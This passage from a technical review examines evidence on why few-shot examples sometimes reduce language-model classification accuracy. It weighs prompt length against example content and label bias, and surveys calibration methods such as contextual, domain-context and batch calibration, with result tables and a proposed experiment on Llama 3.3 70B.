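| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | 14% | +23.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 | 45% | +47.5 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.327 | 0.103 | 0.224 | 31% | +29.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 | 33% | +37.3 |
| Nemotron 8B | 0.277 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 23% | +26.0 |
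| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.219 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 21% | +26.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.201 | 0.033 | 0.168 | 16% | +35.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 | 11% | +14.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 | 13% | +2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | 79% | −2.5 |

The paper's abstract attributes 40% to 79% of the shift to length, but its table gives 11% to 79%. Length explains more than 40% of the shift in only three of the 12 models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1 14B. The DeepSeek model gave no valid answers.

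The contrast between the two correlations is also weaker than it looks, because 0.20 is a Pearson correlation and 0.65 is a rank correlation. The Pearson correlations calculated from the table are 0.37 for the raw shift and 0.42 for the content delta, and the rank correlations are 0.42 and 0.65. Excluding Granite, which fits the trend worst, raises the rank correlation for the content delta to 0.86, although the paper's text says it falls to 0.50.

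A bigger problem is that the content delta mostly reflects how badly a model did without examples. Its rank correlation is −0.83 with zero-shot accuracy but only −0.22 with few-shot accuracy. The models whose states changed most started lower, so they had more to gain, but they did not end up more accurate than the others.

Subtracting the distances is also questionable, because the few-shot and random-text states can be equally far from the zero-shot state in different directions. If both are at a distance of 0.3, the content delta is zero, yet the two states can easily be 0.51 apart. Llama's low content delta therefore doesn't establish Ovcharov's claim that it "barely processes" the examples. Measuring the distance between the two states directly would be a better check.

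Ovcharov reports only internal distances for the random-text prompts, not accuracy. Accuracy would have been more useful, because if random text had lowered it as much as real examples did, prompt length would be a plausible cause of the loss.

### Blocking attention to the examples

Ovcharov did measure accuracy in a second test, on Llama 3.3 70B. The examples stayed in the prompt, but the final token, from which the model produces its answer, could not draw on them at any layer.

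| Prompt | Accuracy | Correct out of 204 |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 58.3% | 119 |
| Examples | 55.9% | 114 |
| Examples, attention blocked | 59.3% | 121 |

Ovcharov concludes that the content of the examples harmed the model while their length helped it. But blocking attention recovered only seven items, and the only evidence that length helped is a two-item lead over zero-shot.

The original five-item loss was not significant, and the two-item lead could not be significant under the exact version of McNemar's test. The seven-item recovery would be significant at the 5% level only if blocking attention made at most one correct answer wrong, and the paper doesn't report that number.

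The block was also incomplete. Information from the examples could still reach the final token through the words of the test item, which come after the examples, so some of it may have influenced the answer. The model was compressed to 4 bits, and Ovcharov can't rule out that this made it vulnerable to the examples.

Other work gives little reason to expect extra length to help. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports a performance drop of at least 7.9% in two models after 30,000 tokens of masked filler.

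Masking can itself lower accuracy, which complicates that result. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026, a different Liu from the author of the fixation study) had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model look up a number in a long text. At 32,000 tokens, masking neutral filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Masking can do this harm because it leaves a gap in the positions, and such gaps were rare or absent in the model's training.

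Those prompts were far longer than Ovcharov's. The tests in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) are closer in length. In those tests, added noise lengthened the average item from 136 to 326 tokens, and performance barely changed. At the length of an ordinary few-shot prompt, the extra tokens may well make no difference to performance.

Ovcharov wants to repeat the masking test on Qwen3 14B with court decisions, but that model classified only one fewer decision correctly when given examples. A model whose accuracy drops sharply with examples would make a much better test.

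### Calibrating with random words from the task

Label bias is easier to remove, because a researcher can correct the label scores without changing the prompt or the model. Contextual calibration does this by measuring the bias on an empty test item such as "N/A". *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) showed that an empty item can miss bias that comes from the task's vocabulary. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J had no preference between "neutral" and "hate" when the test item was a string of random English words. When the random words came from the dataset's tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95.

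Their method, domain-context calibration, has four steps:

1. Collect the words of the unlabelled test items and find the average length of an item.
2. Draw that many words at random to make a meaningless text with the vocabulary of the task.
3. Put this text in place of the test item, after the same examples, and record the probability of each label. Repeat 20 times and average.
4. Divide each label's probability on a real test item by its average from step 3, and choose the label with the largest result.

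With eight examples in the prompt, the correction raised macro F1 by about 10 points for GPT-J over 24 datasets and by about 8 points for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 over 12 datasets. On hate speech, GPT-J's score rose from 32.8 to 61.2. On SST-2, GPT-3's score rose only from 96.0 to 96.3, since the model had little bias to remove there.

These gains don't tell us whether label bias explains why examples hurt. For that, the zero-shot prompt needs the same correction. If *Z* and *F* are the zero-shot and few-shot scores, and *Z′* and *F′* are the scores after correction, the comparison that matters is

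$$Z - F \quad\text{against}\quad Z' - F'$$

Fei and colleagues published the numbers for this comparison, averaged over three tweet tasks (hate speech, irony and offensive language):

| Model | Correction | 0 shots | 8 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 56.0 | 50.8 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | Contextual | 30.9 | 48.4 | 45.9 |
| GPT-J | Domain-context | 65.9 | 64.2 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3 | None | 51.5 | 47.4 | 48.0 |
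| GPT-3 | Contextual | 36.2 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| GPT-3 | Domain-context | 61.4 | 61.8 | 63.1 |

Before domain-context calibration, GPT-3 scored 4.1 points lower with eight examples than with none. After calibration, it scored no lower. GPT-J's loss with eight examples shrank from 5.2 points to 1.7, but its loss with 16 examples grew slightly, from 2.3 points to 3.2. Label bias can therefore account for GPT-3's losses and most of GPT-J's loss with eight examples. This evidence is only suggestive, because the original losses were only about two standard errors.

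A poor correction can mislead. In the contextual calibration rows, the correction cut GPT-J's zero-shot score by 25 points, so eight examples appeared to add 17.5 points when they had caused a loss.

### Batch calibration

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, did away with meaningless text and estimated the bias from real test items:

1. Run the prompt on a batch of unlabelled test items and record the log probability of each label.
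2. Average these values for each label over the batch.
3. Subtract the label's average from its value on each test item.
4. Choose the label with the largest result.

With two labels, the correction removes any bias that all the items share. If the model's preference for "Positive" is *s(x) + b*, as in the earlier section on label bias, then subtracting the batch average leaves

$$s(x) + b - (\bar{s} + b) = s(x) - \bar{s}$$

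and *b* disappears. Suppose four reviews have preferences of 2.5, 1.9, 0.7 and 0.5, so the model calls all of them positive. The average is 1.4, and the corrected values are 1.1, 0.5, −0.7 and −0.9. The last two reviews become negative.

That improves accuracy only if those two reviews are negative. If all four are positive, the method changes two correct answers to wrong ones, so it suits batches with roughly equal numbers of each class. It would be a poor fit for the Ukrainian court decisions, where 84% of the claims were granted.

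With one example per class, batch calibration raised average accuracy on 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4% for the small version of Google's PaLM 2 and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the large one. It also made accuracy depend less on the choice of examples. On SST-2, the large model's standard deviation across five example sets fell from 5.2 points to 0.6, so most of that spread came from label bias. With calibration, accuracy generally rose as the number of examples per class increased from zero to four.

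Contextual calibration did not restore the accuracy that the small GPT-3 lost on CB, the small inference dataset, when given one example. This made it look as if the example had led the model to do the wrong task. Zhou and colleagues instead suggest that the method fails on pairs of texts because two "N/A" inputs match, so the model predicts that the second follows from the first. On CB, contextual calibration lowered the small PaLM 2's accuracy from 45.7% to 29.6%, while batch calibration raised it to 78.2%. Label bias may therefore have caused GPT-3's drop in accuracy on CB, though nobody seems to have tried batch calibration on that model.

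*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) points out that calibration methods such as batch and contextual calibration cannot change the direction of a model's decisions, so they wouldn't help if examples with flipped labels made a model rate bad reviews above good ones.

### Tests on instruction-tuned models

Label bias seems to reduce accuracy less in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten sets of yes-or-no, inference and multiple-choice questions, with two examples in each prompt. Batch calibration raised the base model's accuracy by 6.5 points on average and the instruction-tuned model's by 1.3. Their own method, which estimates the averages from 100 labelled questions with equal numbers from each class, raised accuracy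 by 7.0 and 1.6 points respectively.

Some effects were larger than the averages. On the two inference datasets, their method still added 3.7 and 4.7 points to the instruction-tuned model's accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, it made almost no difference to either model.

Bhatt and Ivanova also tried reusing a correction from one type of prompt on another, such as from zero-shot to few-shot. Only 65 of 624 transfers kept at least 80% of the benefit. The bias evidently changes with the prompt, so a fair comparison of zero-shot and few-shot prompts must estimate it separately for each. But they compared correction methods only on few-shot prompts, so their results don't show whether correction would stop few-shot prompts from doing worse than zero-shot ones.

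A task instruction may provide some of the same benefit as calibration. On the three tweet tasks, Fei and colleagues found that domain-context calibration raised the score of text-davinci-002, an early instruction-tuned model, by 13.4 points when the prompt had only examples and by 4.0 points when it also had an instruction.

However, severe bias can persist after instruction tuning. In Guo and Yuan's label-collapse study, one of the five models was the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which gave nearly every item the same label with many pairs of label names. On the 45 collapsed two-class cases, domain-context calibration did no better than contextual calibration. Batch calibration rebalanced all 45 and also worked on 824 of the 894 collapsed cases in four-class AG News.

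Rebalancing a model's answers doesn't always restore its accuracy. On three further pairs of label names, batch calibration rebalanced the answers in all 298 collapsed cases but restored accuracy in only 207. In the other 91, the examples may have damaged the model's ability to tell the classes apart, or the model may never have been able to do so with those label names. Corrected zero-shot accuracies would help distinguish these explanations.

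### The 40 points that calibration left

In the fixation study, contextual calibration brought Pythia-1B's accuracy on the animal task back to only 60%. Liu calls the remaining 40 points a "fixation residual" and treats them as evidence of a cause beyond label bias.

That figure assumes that accuracy should have returned to 100%. Balanced, correct examples gave only 56%, and by that standard there is no residual.

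Liu also implies that batch calibration left the same residual, but the appendix gives results only for contextual calibration. Because the score counts only descriptions of dogs, a better test would be to run batch calibration on equal numbers of dog and cat descriptions. The negation task, where contextual calibration made no difference, is more likely to show damage that this method can't repair.

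### An experiment still to run

No one has tried any of these interventions on a large, well-documented few-shot loss in a strong instruction-tuned model. Llama 3.3 70B's 27-point loss on AG News is the obvious candidate, because the model's weights are public and the dataset has the same number of articles on each topic, which batch calibration requires.

A researcher could test three prompts with the same instruction: one with no examples, one with random text, and one with real examples, using at least ten example sets. The researcher would then apply batch calibration to all three. If label bias caused the drop in few-shot accuracy, calibration should close the gap between the zero-shot and few-shot scores. If length caused it, random text should lower accuracy too. If the drop remained after calibration and random text did not lower accuracy, the cause would be something else in the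 content of the examples. Blocking attention to the examples from every later token, not just the last one, should then restore accuracy.

The original scores came from written answers, but calibration adjusts label probabilities, so the researcher would first have to check that the loss in accuracy also appears when answers are scored by those probabilities. Otherwise, calibration would have no lost accuracy to restore.
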